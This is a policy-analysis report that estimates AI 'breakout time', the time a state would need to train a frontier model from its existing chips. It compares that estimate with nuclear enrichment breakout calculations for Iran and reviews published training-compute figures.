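# How long a state would need to train a frontier AI model from the chips it already has

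## What a breakout estimate measures and how it is calculated

For AI, breakout time is the time between a state's decision to abandon a limit on training and its completion of a specified kind of model. Analysts borrowed the term from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for a weapon. To estimate AI breakout time, they divide the amount of computation needed to train the model by the rate at which the state's chips can perform it, which gives the training time. They then add the time the state would need to prepare for training and to finish the model afterwards.

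### Frontier models, training runs and compute caps

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. That limit keeps moving, so lawmakers who need a fixed definition base it on the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. California's legal definition, in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

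Training gives a model its abilities. The developer feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts billions of internal numbers (the weights) to make the error slightly smaller, and repeats these steps a very large number of times. A training run is this whole process from start to finish. Developers train models on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends. A cluster is a group of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one run.

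Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. Post-training turns the pretrained model into a capable system through later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, while post-training takes less computation and a great deal of labour.

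A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation in a training run, or on the chips a party may hold or connect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, separates limits on total training FLOP, limits on post-training FLOP, and limits on processing speed in FLOP per second. A limit on total FLOP restricts the size of a run, while a limit on speed restricts how fast anyone can complete a run of any size, so it delays even a party that means to cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would combine limits on training and chips. It would ban training runs above a set size and also ban large concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities.

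The understandings that the United States and China have reached in recent months do not cap compute. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

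### Why the parties to a cap would want an estimate

A cap on training can leave existing chips in place. Data centres that trained earlier models could then keep running them for users, and most governments would want that service to continue. But a state could later use the same chips to train a prohibited model.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time may be too short under their own draft agreement, which lets existing chips remain. A country that broke the agreement might move quickly and leave others little time to stop it. If the parties instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to let the chips stay, expecting that good verification and a real will to enforce the agreement would be enough. Whether they are right depends partly on how long breakout would take. A party that thinks a rival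 could have a new frontier model in six weeks should want a much stricter agreement than one that thinks it would take two years.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower, that have both paused. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader keeps its lead only if the time to detect the violation plus the time to restart its own programme is shorter than the follower's catch-up time. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, but 8.6 months if it cheats a year in, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. Detection after ten months would therefore be soon enough for a violation at the start, provided the leader could restart in under two months, but too late for one a year in. The required intensity of monitoring is also inversely proportional to the time available to respond,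 so halving that time doubles the monitoring needed. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the growth in computing power drives the result. With a fixed chip stock, the catch-up time would not shrink for this reason, but detection time would still have to be compared with breakout time.

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw after a period of notice, and drafters can use breakout estimates to choose that period. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes four months, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. The notice period is meant to let signatories leave in time to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build the facilities. That state would still have to train its model after construction, so on Finke's assumptions the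 signatories have somewhat more than four months.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Breakout time starts when the state decides to break out. Other governments may not learn of the decision until the state announces it or takes chips off their usual work, or until much later. Breakout time is therefore the most warning they could have, and they will usually have less. If breakout takes 400 days and other governments notice on day 100, they have 300 days to act.

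Because the estimate starts from the decision to break out, it also depends on how prepared the state is on that day. A cap on large training runs might permit a state to collect data, write software and run small experiments. A state that spent the years of the agreement doing so will break out sooner than one with identical chips that did not. The chips are easier to estimate than this preparation, because the calculation counts only those the state controls on the first day and excludes later purchases and production.

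In this report, breakout time ends when the state has trained and post-trained a model with a stated training compute. A different endpoint would change the estimate. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the research group Epoch AI, lead time ends when the developer deploys the model. Gan's catch-up time ends when the follower matches its rival.

An endpoint in FLOP has the advantage that anyone can calculate with it before the training happens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists this among the main attractions of training compute as a regulatory measure. It also warns that the link between pretraining computation and a model's abilities has weakened, since developers now get much of their improvement in other ways. A state that reaches the stated FLOP total therefore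 has a very large model, but not necessarily one as good as its rival's.

### Run time

The central part of the calculation is a division:

run time = training compute ÷ (chips × available share × rated speed × utilization)

The top of the fraction is the size of the job in FLOP. The bottom is the number of useful FLOP that the state can do each second. The five inputs are these:

- Training compute is the total for the model the state wants, with pretraining and post-training together.
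- Chips means the chip stock, all the accelerators the state controls at the start, whether they are running, in storage or awaiting installation.
- The available share is the fraction of that stock that the state can put into the training run, after allowing for chips that must do other work or that lack power or a usable network.
- Rated speed is the maximum number of FLOP per second that the manufacturer states for one chip.
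- Utilization is the useful training computation as a fraction of that maximum, averaged over the whole run, including the hours when the run has stopped.

States own many types of chip, which can be converted into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent has the same rated speed as one Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, so a chip with twice that speed counts as two. Erben and colleagues give the H100's speed as close to 10^15 FLOP per second for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which they describe as the industry standard format for training. Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the rated speed, so the speed and the utilization have to refer to the same format. Multiplying the 8-bit speed by a utilization from 16-bit training would make the estimated training time about half as long as it should be.

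Take a state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents that can free half of them. Each chip is rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and delivers 40% of that, and the target model needs 5×10^27 FLOP, fifty times the line in California's definition. Then:

1,000,000 × 0.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2×10^20 useful FLOP per second

5×10^27 ÷ (2×10^20) = 25,000,000 seconds, or about 289 days

If the state could put its whole fleet into the run, the available share would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the run would take about 145 days at 40% utilization. That would mean switching off every other service the chips provide. Even if every chip also worked at its full rated speed throughout, which does not happen in practice, the run would take 58 days.

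A run of 289 days, or about nine and a half months, is long by present standards. Erben and colleagues put the usual length for leading models at two to four months. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to expect that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. One is that a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. A state confined to the chips it already has cannot wait for better ones, although it might still gain from better methods.

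The formula rearranges one that researchers use to estimate how much computation went into existing models. Erben and colleagues write it as chips times peak speed times duration times utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of models, applies the same multiplication to ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported about 2,500 days of work on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a rated speed of 1.25×10^14 FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization and gets 8.1×10^21 FLOP. A breakout estimate instead fixes the computation and solves for the time. The arithmetic is just as reliable, but the inputs are less so, because the run has not happened and there is no record of how many chips took part or how well they worked.

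### From run time to breakout time

Training cannot begin on the day of the decision, and the model is not ready on the day the chips finish their work. The full formula is:

breakout time = the longer of (cluster preparation, pipeline preparation) + run time + finishing work

Cluster preparation gets the chips working together. It covers clearing other work off them, moving them if they are in the wrong places, constructing or adapting buildings, and connecting power, cooling and the interconnect (the links that carry data between chips). Pipeline preparation is assembling the training data, choosing the model's design, and writing and testing the software. Finishing work is the calendar time staff need after the main computation to test the model, fix the problems they find and make final adjustments. It excludes the chip-time for post-training, which is already counted in the run's 5×10^27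 FLOP.

The formula takes the longer of the two preparations because different people can do them at the same time. Engineers can filter the training data before electricians have finished work on the building. Erben and colleagues give a typical timeline for an AI company, counting back from the first day of training. Infrastructure planning comes 3 to 12 months before that day, model design 1 to 3 months before, and scaling experiments (small trial runs that help predict how the large one will behave) 2 to 6 weeks before. These stages can overlap, since the company can refine its design while the data centre is being built. The timeline describes firms in ordinary commercial conditions, and a government in a hurry might shorten parts of it.

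Suppose, purely for illustration, that cluster preparation takes 120 days, pipeline preparation 90 and finishing work 30. The run starts on day 120 and ends on day 409, and the model is ready on day 439. Cutting pipeline preparation to 30 days would save no time, because the run still could not start until the cluster was ready. Cutting cluster preparation to 60 days would save only 30 days, because the software would not be ready until day 90. Engineers call the chain of steps that sets the total time the critical path. Here it includes cluster preparation until that step falls below 90 days, and pipeline preparation after that.

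The overlap is limited because scaling experiments need chips. A state whose accelerators are already running can set some aside for experiments in the first week, but a state with none installed must first get at least a small cluster running. That part of the two preparations has to happen in sequence, so the formula slightly underestimates the time needed in this case.

A state with a shorter training run can still have a longer breakout time, because breakout time also includes preparation. Suppose a state has ten million H100-equivalents, ten times the stock in the example, but all of them are still in crates. If it used half of them on the same terms, the run would take 29 days. Before the run, though, it would have to find buildings and electricity for the chips, install them, connect them and track down the faults. The state with one million chips may already have half a million running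 in a working cluster, in which case it needs very little preparation before its 289-day run. The first state's run is 260 days shorter, so if its preparation takes more than 260 days longer, it finishes second, assuming the same finishing work.

The state could start training before it had installed all its chips. The training run in the example takes about 145 million chip-days (500,000 chips for 289 days). If the state installed 5,000 chips a day (an invented rate) and each chip joined the run as soon as it was in place, the run would finish on about day 241. By then 1.2 million chips would be in use and the other 8.8 million would still be in crates. This estimate is generous, since it assumes that the buildings are ready on the first day and that a training run can absorb new chips continuously. Doubling the installation rate would bring the finish forward to about day 170, while doubling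 the stockpile would not change it.

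## How nuclear breakout time is calculated, and how far the comparison holds

Nuclear analysts also estimate breakout time by dividing an amount of work by the speed of the machines that do it. The work is enriching enough uranium for one bomb, and the machines are centrifuges. Iran is the best-documented case because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, spent years counting its centrifuges and weighing its uranium. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA) chose its limits so that breakout would take at least a year.

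### Centrifuges, cascades and the significant quantity

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5% U-235, while weapons use about 90%.

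A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving the gas near the axis richer in U-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. The enriched product leaves at one end of the cascade, and a much larger amount of depleted uranium, called the tails, leaves at the other.

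The IAEA's yardstick for a bomb's worth of material is the "significant quantity". For highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20% or more, this is 25 kg of U-235 (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*), which is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90%.

### The separative-work formula

The effort behind a kilogram of 90% uranium depends on what went into the cascade and on how much U-235 the operator left in the tails. Physicists allow for both by measuring effort in separative work units (SWU). The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* traces the idea to Paul Dirac, who in 1941 gave every mixture of isotopes a value. The value of a quantity of uranium is its mass multiplied by V(x), where x is the fraction of U-235:

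V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Sorting uranium into a richer part and a poorer part therefore raises its total value, and the separative work is the size of that increase. For P kilograms of product, T of tails and F of feed (the uranium put in):

separative work = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

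For example, a state might make one significant quantity from natural uranium, which is 0.711% U-235, and leave tails that are 0.3% U-235. The U-235 in the feed must equal the U-235 in the product and tails combined, which determines how much feed the state needs.

Product: 25 ÷ 0.9 = 27.78 kg

Feed: 27.78 × (0.9 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) = about 6,062 kg

Tails: the remaining 6,035 kg

Values: V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771, V(0.00711) = 4.869

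Separative work: (27.78 × 1.758) + (6,035 × 5.771) − (6,062 × 4.869) = about 5,360 SWU

This is 193 SWU for each kilogram of product. The Washington Institute published the physicist Richard Garwin's spreadsheet for such calculations, which gives 170 SWU per kilogram with 0.4% tails. Leaving more U-235 in the tails saves 12% of the work but uses a third more natural uranium. A country with plenty of uranium and few centrifuges would accept that trade.

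The 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, each producing roughly 1 SWU a year. At that rate, 5,360 SWU would take 1.06 years, or 387 days, close to the one-year target.

That result needs two corrections, one that lengthens the time and one that shortens it. In *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, Lincy and Milhollin (2015) calculated from production records that an IR-1 averaged 0.79 SWU a year, which is below its rated output. At that rate, breakout would take 489 days instead of 387. But the deal also let Iran keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, containing about 203 kg of uranium. Using that first would reduce the total work to about 4,400 SWU, which would take 318 days at the rated output and 403 at the lower one, a range that includes one year.

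### Starting from uranium that is already enriched

Most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium comes at the beginning, when the operator has to process tonnes of material to remove U-238. The same formula, with the same product, tails and 5,060 machines at 1 SWU a year, gives these results for richer starting material:

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
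| Natural (0.711%) | 6,062 kg | 5,360 SWU | 387 days |
| 3.67% | 739 kg | 1,920 SWU | 138 days |
| 20% | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 37 days |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 9 days |

Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes 64% of the work needed to reach weapon grade, and enriching it to 60% takes 98%. The 42 kg in the last row matches the amount that Fortune (2025) reported as theoretically enough for one bomb. A state with 49 kg of the 60% material could go faster by leaving the tails at 20%, which would require only 62 SWU, or four and a half days on the same machines.

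In December 2024, Iran began feeding 20% uranium instead of 5% into two linked cascades at its Fordow plant (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*). The richer feed raised the plant's monthly output of 60% uranium almost sevenfold, to 31.9 kg, with no new centrifuges. Iran could not have kept this up for long, because it was using 112 kg of 20% uranium a month and making only 12 kg.

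### Published estimates for Iran, 2015 to 2026

Before the deal, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two or three months. The US government said the deal would raise it to a year, but some experts disputed this during the negotiations. In March 2015 Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wrote in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that the 6,500 centrifuges then under discussion would need about nine months, or seven to eight if Iran kept some low-enriched uranium. He assumed that a bomb requires 5,000 SWU and that each centrifuge produces 1 SWU a year. The final deal allowed Iran to operate 5,060 centrifuges, which on those assumptions would need about twelve months without a stock of low-enriched uranium.

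Lincy and Milhollin also arrived at twelve months, but from different assumptions. They assumed a bomb with 16 kg of uranium in its core, which takes about 4,000 SWU, and centrifuges that each produced 0.79 SWU a year. The smaller bomb offsets the weaker centrifuges, so the agreement between the two estimates is poor evidence that either has the right inputs. According to the Belfer Center's *How to Make Sure Iran's One Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, Heinonen and a colleague also warned that nobody outside Iran knew the IR-1's exact output.

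A bigger disagreement was over centrifuges in storage. Iran had about 1,000 newer IR-2m centrifuges, which Heinonen rated at 5 SWU a year each, enough to roughly double its capacity. The deal put them in storage, and the official estimate assumed they would stay there. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, thought Iran would probably reinstall them. Its *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) calculates that this alone would cut breakout time from twelve months to seven. How fast Iran could do this was also uncertain. According to the think tank FPRI (2015), the Institute's analysts could find no way of disabling centrifuges that would take more than six months to reverse, and North Korea had undone many such measures faster than expected.

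The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. The Congressional Research Service records that a State Department official put breakout at as little as one week by March 2022, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025. The drop from a year to a week follows from the formula. By Albright and colleagues' count, the centrifuges Iran had installed in early 2025 had a capacity of about 58,800 SWU a year. They would have needed 33 days to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium, but only 19 hours from uranium already enriched to 60%.

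A real breakout would have taken longer than 19 hours, because enrichment would no longer be the slowest step. Albright and colleagues estimated less than a week for the first 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, using Fordow alone, and three weeks for enough to make seven bombs. Operators may have to rearrange the cascades for the higher enrichment, and they must run them for a time after start-up before drawing off any product. These delays can make up most of a one-week breakout time, though they add little to a one-year one.

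Some estimates differed because they had different endpoints. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* starts from Iran's 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contains slightly more than 25 kg of U-235, so Iran already had a significant quantity and needed no time to produce one. The Institute's September 2023 estimate was 12 days, according to Bernard (2023), *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*, because it covered the further enrichment to weapon grade.

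A return to the 2015 limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges and would have kept that knowledge. Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, estimated 4.8 to 6.5 months, depending on which centrifuges Iran had, even if it put its extra machines in storage. They wrote for JINSA, an advocacy group, but State Department officials also expected less than a year.

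Since June 2025 nobody outside Iran has had good inputs for the calculation. Israel and the United States bombed the country's three known working enrichment plants that month. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) gives the IAEA's estimate that Iran then had 440.9 kg of 60% uranium, enough for ten weapons after further enrichment. A year later, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) noted that the IAEA could no longer report the size or location of the stock or the condition of the centrifuges. As of November 2026, inspectors had still not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A working plant with a capacity of just 1,000 SWU a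 year could turn 42 kg of the 60% uranium into weapon-grade material in 46 days, but if Iran has no working plant, it would first have to build one.

### From enriched uranium to a weapon

All these figures measure only the time needed to produce a certain quantity of gas. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* explains that, to make a bomb, Iran would have to convert the gas to powder, make a metal core from it, and assemble the core with the other components. Then it would have to fit the weapon to a missile. The association estimates that this would take several months or longer.

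When negotiators completed the deal, US intelligence agencies thought the steps other than enrichment would take Iran a year. Iran could work on those steps while its centrifuges ran, so the whole weapon would also take about a year. By 2022 enrichment time had fallen fiftyfold, to a week, but a State Department official still estimated about a year for the other steps. Those steps now determined how long a weapon would take, so the total had barely changed.

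Estimates of this part vary more because there is no formula like the one for separative work, and they depend on judgements about designs, equipment and people. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said "several months" in 2023. The Israeli institute INSS (2025) reported professional estimates of several months but less than a year. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) reported that in spring 2026, after two months of renewed war, US intelligence still put the time to a bomb at roughly a year. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reported that the Institute for Science and International Security found a major setback that same spring, citing wrecked facilities and the deaths of key personnel.

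### The two calculations term by term

| Uranium enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Target model |
| Separative work, in SWU | Training compute, in FLOP |
| Centrifuges | Chips |
| Share of centrifuges that can enrich for the bomb | Available share |
| Rated SWU per machine per year | Rated FLOP per second per chip |
| Actual output as a fraction of the rating | Utilization |
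| Cascade and its piping | Cluster and its interconnect |
| Rearranging and starting cascades | Cluster preparation |
| Designing the weapon | Pipeline preparation |
| Making the core and assembling the weapon | Finishing work |
| Stock of enriched uranium | A model that is already partly trained |

The terms for the machines match well between the two calculations. In early 2025, Iran's installed centrifuges had a capacity of 58,800 SWU a year, of which those enriching uranium accounted for 43,800. If Iran could use no others, its available share would be 74%. An IR-1 centrifuge rated at 1 SWU a year that delivers 0.79 has a utilization of 79%, compared with the 40% assumed in the AI example.

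Converting chips to H100-equivalents also has a precedent. Iran's long-term plan under the deal, which the Institute for Science and International Security published, based the number of newer centrifuges it could install in the deal's later years on their output. Iran could have 3,500 machines if each did 3.6 SWU a year, or 2,500 if each did 5, for a total of about 12,500 SWU a year either way. But the permitted number stopped falling at 5 SWU, so Iran could have reached 15,000 by developing a machine that did 6. A cap that counts chips without adjusting for their speed has the same loophole.

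Cascades and clusters are less alike in how their output combines. Two enrichment plants that each make 14 kg of weapon-grade uranium have together made enough for a bomb, even with no connection between them. Half-training a separate model on each of two clusters does not produce one finished model, because chips in a training run have to exchange data throughout. Their location and the connections between them therefore matter.

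The last row has no counterpart in the AI formula, which assumes that training starts from scratch. A state could instead continue training a permitted model it already has. If that model had taken 10^27 FLOP and all of this counted towards the 5×10^27 target, the run in the example would shorten from 289 days to 231. It is doubtful that all of it would count, since the new model might need a different size or design, whereas uranium at 60% is equally useful regardless of who enriched it or how.

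### Where the comparison fails

Chips and centrifuges can both be reused, but centrifuges also need uranium, which is used up and which an agreement can restrict separately. The 2015 deal capped Iran's enriched stock as well as its centrifuges. Albright (2015) estimates in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* that the permitted centrifuges would make about 100 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a month, a third of the cap, so Iran would have to dilute or export some almost monthly or stop production. Training data is not scarce in the same way, because a state can copy and reuse it. Inspectors also cannot ship the data abroad and be sure that no copies remain.

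The finished products differ in the same way. A second bomb takes as much enriched uranium as the first. The Arms Control Association argues that Iran would be very unlikely to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty for one untested weapon, so the usual one-bomb estimate has an unrealistic endpoint. One model is a more realistic goal, because a state can copy it at almost no cost and run the copies on the half a million chips that are free once training ends.

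Physics also constrains the amount of work less in AI than in uranium enrichment. Experts disagree about how much uranium a bomb needs, but there is a minimum, because too little will not explode. Lincy and Milhollin cite estimates as low as 7 kg, for designers of medium skill who accept a smaller explosion, compared with the 27.8 kg in a significant quantity. The deal's 5,060 centrifuges would take 97 days to produce 7 kg, and 387 days to produce 27.8 kg. No comparable law sets 5×10^27 FLOP as the point at which a model becomes dangerous or catches up with a rival's. An analyst has to choose that figure, and a rival's progress can make it out of date before the training run ends.

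The enrichment work needed for a given bomb also stays the same over time. Better centrifuges do more SWU in a year, but enriching uranium from 0.711% to 90% U-235 with 0.3% tails will always take 193 SWU per kilogram of product. By contrast, better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to train a model of a given ability, so an estimate of training time can become too long even if the state acquires no more chips.

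Finally, AI may speed up its own development. An AI model can help its developers write software, filter data and look for better training methods, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. How much time this saves depends on which step it shortens. In the earlier example, faster pipeline work would save no time because the cluster takes longer to prepare, but a training method that halved the computation would save about 145 days. A state with strong permitted models could start using them to look for such a method on or before the first day.

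### Why the calculation is still useful

These differences affect the target and the amount of work more than the method of division. They make an AI breakout time a less reliable prediction than a nuclear one, but negotiators in the Iran talks used breakout time for more than prediction. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it was "a useful metric to help quantify" what American negotiators wanted. It gave them a common unit for limits that are otherwise hard to compare, such as 1,000 fewer centrifuges and a smaller uranium stock. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* similarly defends it as a way to compare scenarios, but warns that even a useful construct can be taken too far.

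The negotiators could also start with the breakout time they wanted and calculate how many machines to allow. One proposal of September 2026 would use this approach for an AI pause. In the AI example, suppose the parties want the training run alone to last at least two years. With half the chips available and 40% utilization, the state could own at most about 396,000 H100-equivalents, rather than a million.

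Comparisons of this kind can hold despite a large error in the inputs. If the target model needed 10^28 FLOP, twice the assumed figure, the run on the original million-chip stock would take 579 days instead of 289. Halving the stock would still double the run time, so the parties would still be right about by what factor the cut had lengthened the run.

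## How much computation the target model needs

Run time is proportional to training compute. If the target model needed a quarter of the assumed 5×10^27 FLOP, the run in the illustrative case would take 72 days instead of 289. Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's training compute because AI companies keep it secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

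### Estimating training compute from outside

One method starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. If a model has N parameters (another word for its weights) and trains on D tokens (words or pieces of words), then:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these models, N counts only the parameters used for each token.

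The formula is a good approximation, but outsiders rarely know N or D. Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commentator Vladimir Nesov revised a guess about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens:

6 × (6.5×10^11) × (7.8×10^13) = 3.0×10^26 FLOP

Anthropic then disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov now suggests 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 7.3×10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier figure. He assumes that training data grows in proportion to model size, so the computation grows with the square of the parameter count.

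His first figure is in 8-bit operations and his second is in 16-bit operations, which run at about half the speed. His hardware estimate therefore fell only by half, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

The other main method multiplies chips, rated speed, time and utilization, as in the ImageGPT example. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, where each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. At the illustrative 40% utilization:

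Low: 40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2×10^26 FLOP

High: 100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5.7×10^26 FLOP

The cluster size and the training duration are unlikely to be both at the high end or both at the low end of their ranges. If the two errors are independent, an 80% range is roughly 1.5×10^26 to 4.6×10^26 operations, which still spans a factor of three. A different utilization would shift the whole range. Satellite images can help establish how many chips a site holds, but not how many of them worked on one model.

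When developers reveal too little for either method, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores. This overestimates the compute used by unusually efficient developers, and Anthropic may be one. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said publicly in December 2026 that people generally overestimate the compute behind its models, and IT之家 reports that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

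### The largest known runs of 2025 and 2026

As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's run for Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since passed it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly an octillion calculations for Astra, or just under 10^27.

The Anthropic disclosure suggests a lower figure. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report. backslashN notes that these totals include post-training. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, were among them. He assumes 3×10^26 FLOP for the first Fable 5 model and guesses 1.5×10^27 for Anthropic's next, larger one, which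 has not yet begun pretraining.

The last column below gives the time that the illustrative state's 500,000 available chips would need for a run of each size.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | Anthropic's disclosure | under 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2–5.7×10^26 | chips × time | 7–33 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3×10^26 | Nesov's working assumption | 17 days |
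| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | Epoch AI | 29 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | just under 10^27 | press figure, cited by Parekh | 58 days |
| Illustrative target | 5×10^27 | chosen for this report | 289 days |

The Grok 4 and Astra figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, the illustrative target is well above every known run, at about five times Astra and ten times Grok 4, so it is closer to a guess about the next generation. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), which would bring the largest run to 5×10^27 about a year after Astra. The growth has not been smooth, as GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expected this to be temporary.

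If a state wanted only to match Astra and knew how OpenAI had trained it, its breakout time would be 208 days, compared with 439 in the illustrative case. This includes the 120 days of preparation and 30 days of finishing work assumed earlier. For a model under 10^26 FLOP, the breakout time would be at most 156 days, including the same 150 days of preparation and finishing work.

### What the total includes

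Published figures for "training compute" can cover different things. The narrowest figures count only the final pretraining run, which produced the model the developer kept. Broader ones may add reinforcement learning, the experimental runs the developer made beforehand to test its methods, and failed runs. Total research computation also includes generating synthetic data, basic research, and work on models that the company never releases. The 5×10^27 FLOP in the illustrative case covers only the final pretraining run and the post-training of one model.

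For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series of 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the computation already spent on the base model. The gain in ability was disproportionately large. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares models by their pretraining loss, which reflects how well a raw pretrained model can compress text (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, while GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss of 0.876. But 机器之心 reports that on Anthropic's general capability index, GPT-4o scores 127, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149. An analyst who set the target by pretraining alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

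Reinforcement learning has probably taken a larger share of training computation since 2024. Anthropic now trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and Kaplan expects that a limit covering only pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less fully than pretraining does, so the same number of FLOPs takes longer.

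The evidence on experiments comes from company accounts. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing on the stock exchange:

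| Company | R&D computation | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model and related ones, the share would be about 12%. All three figures are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The accounts also don't separate failed runs from experiments that went as planned.

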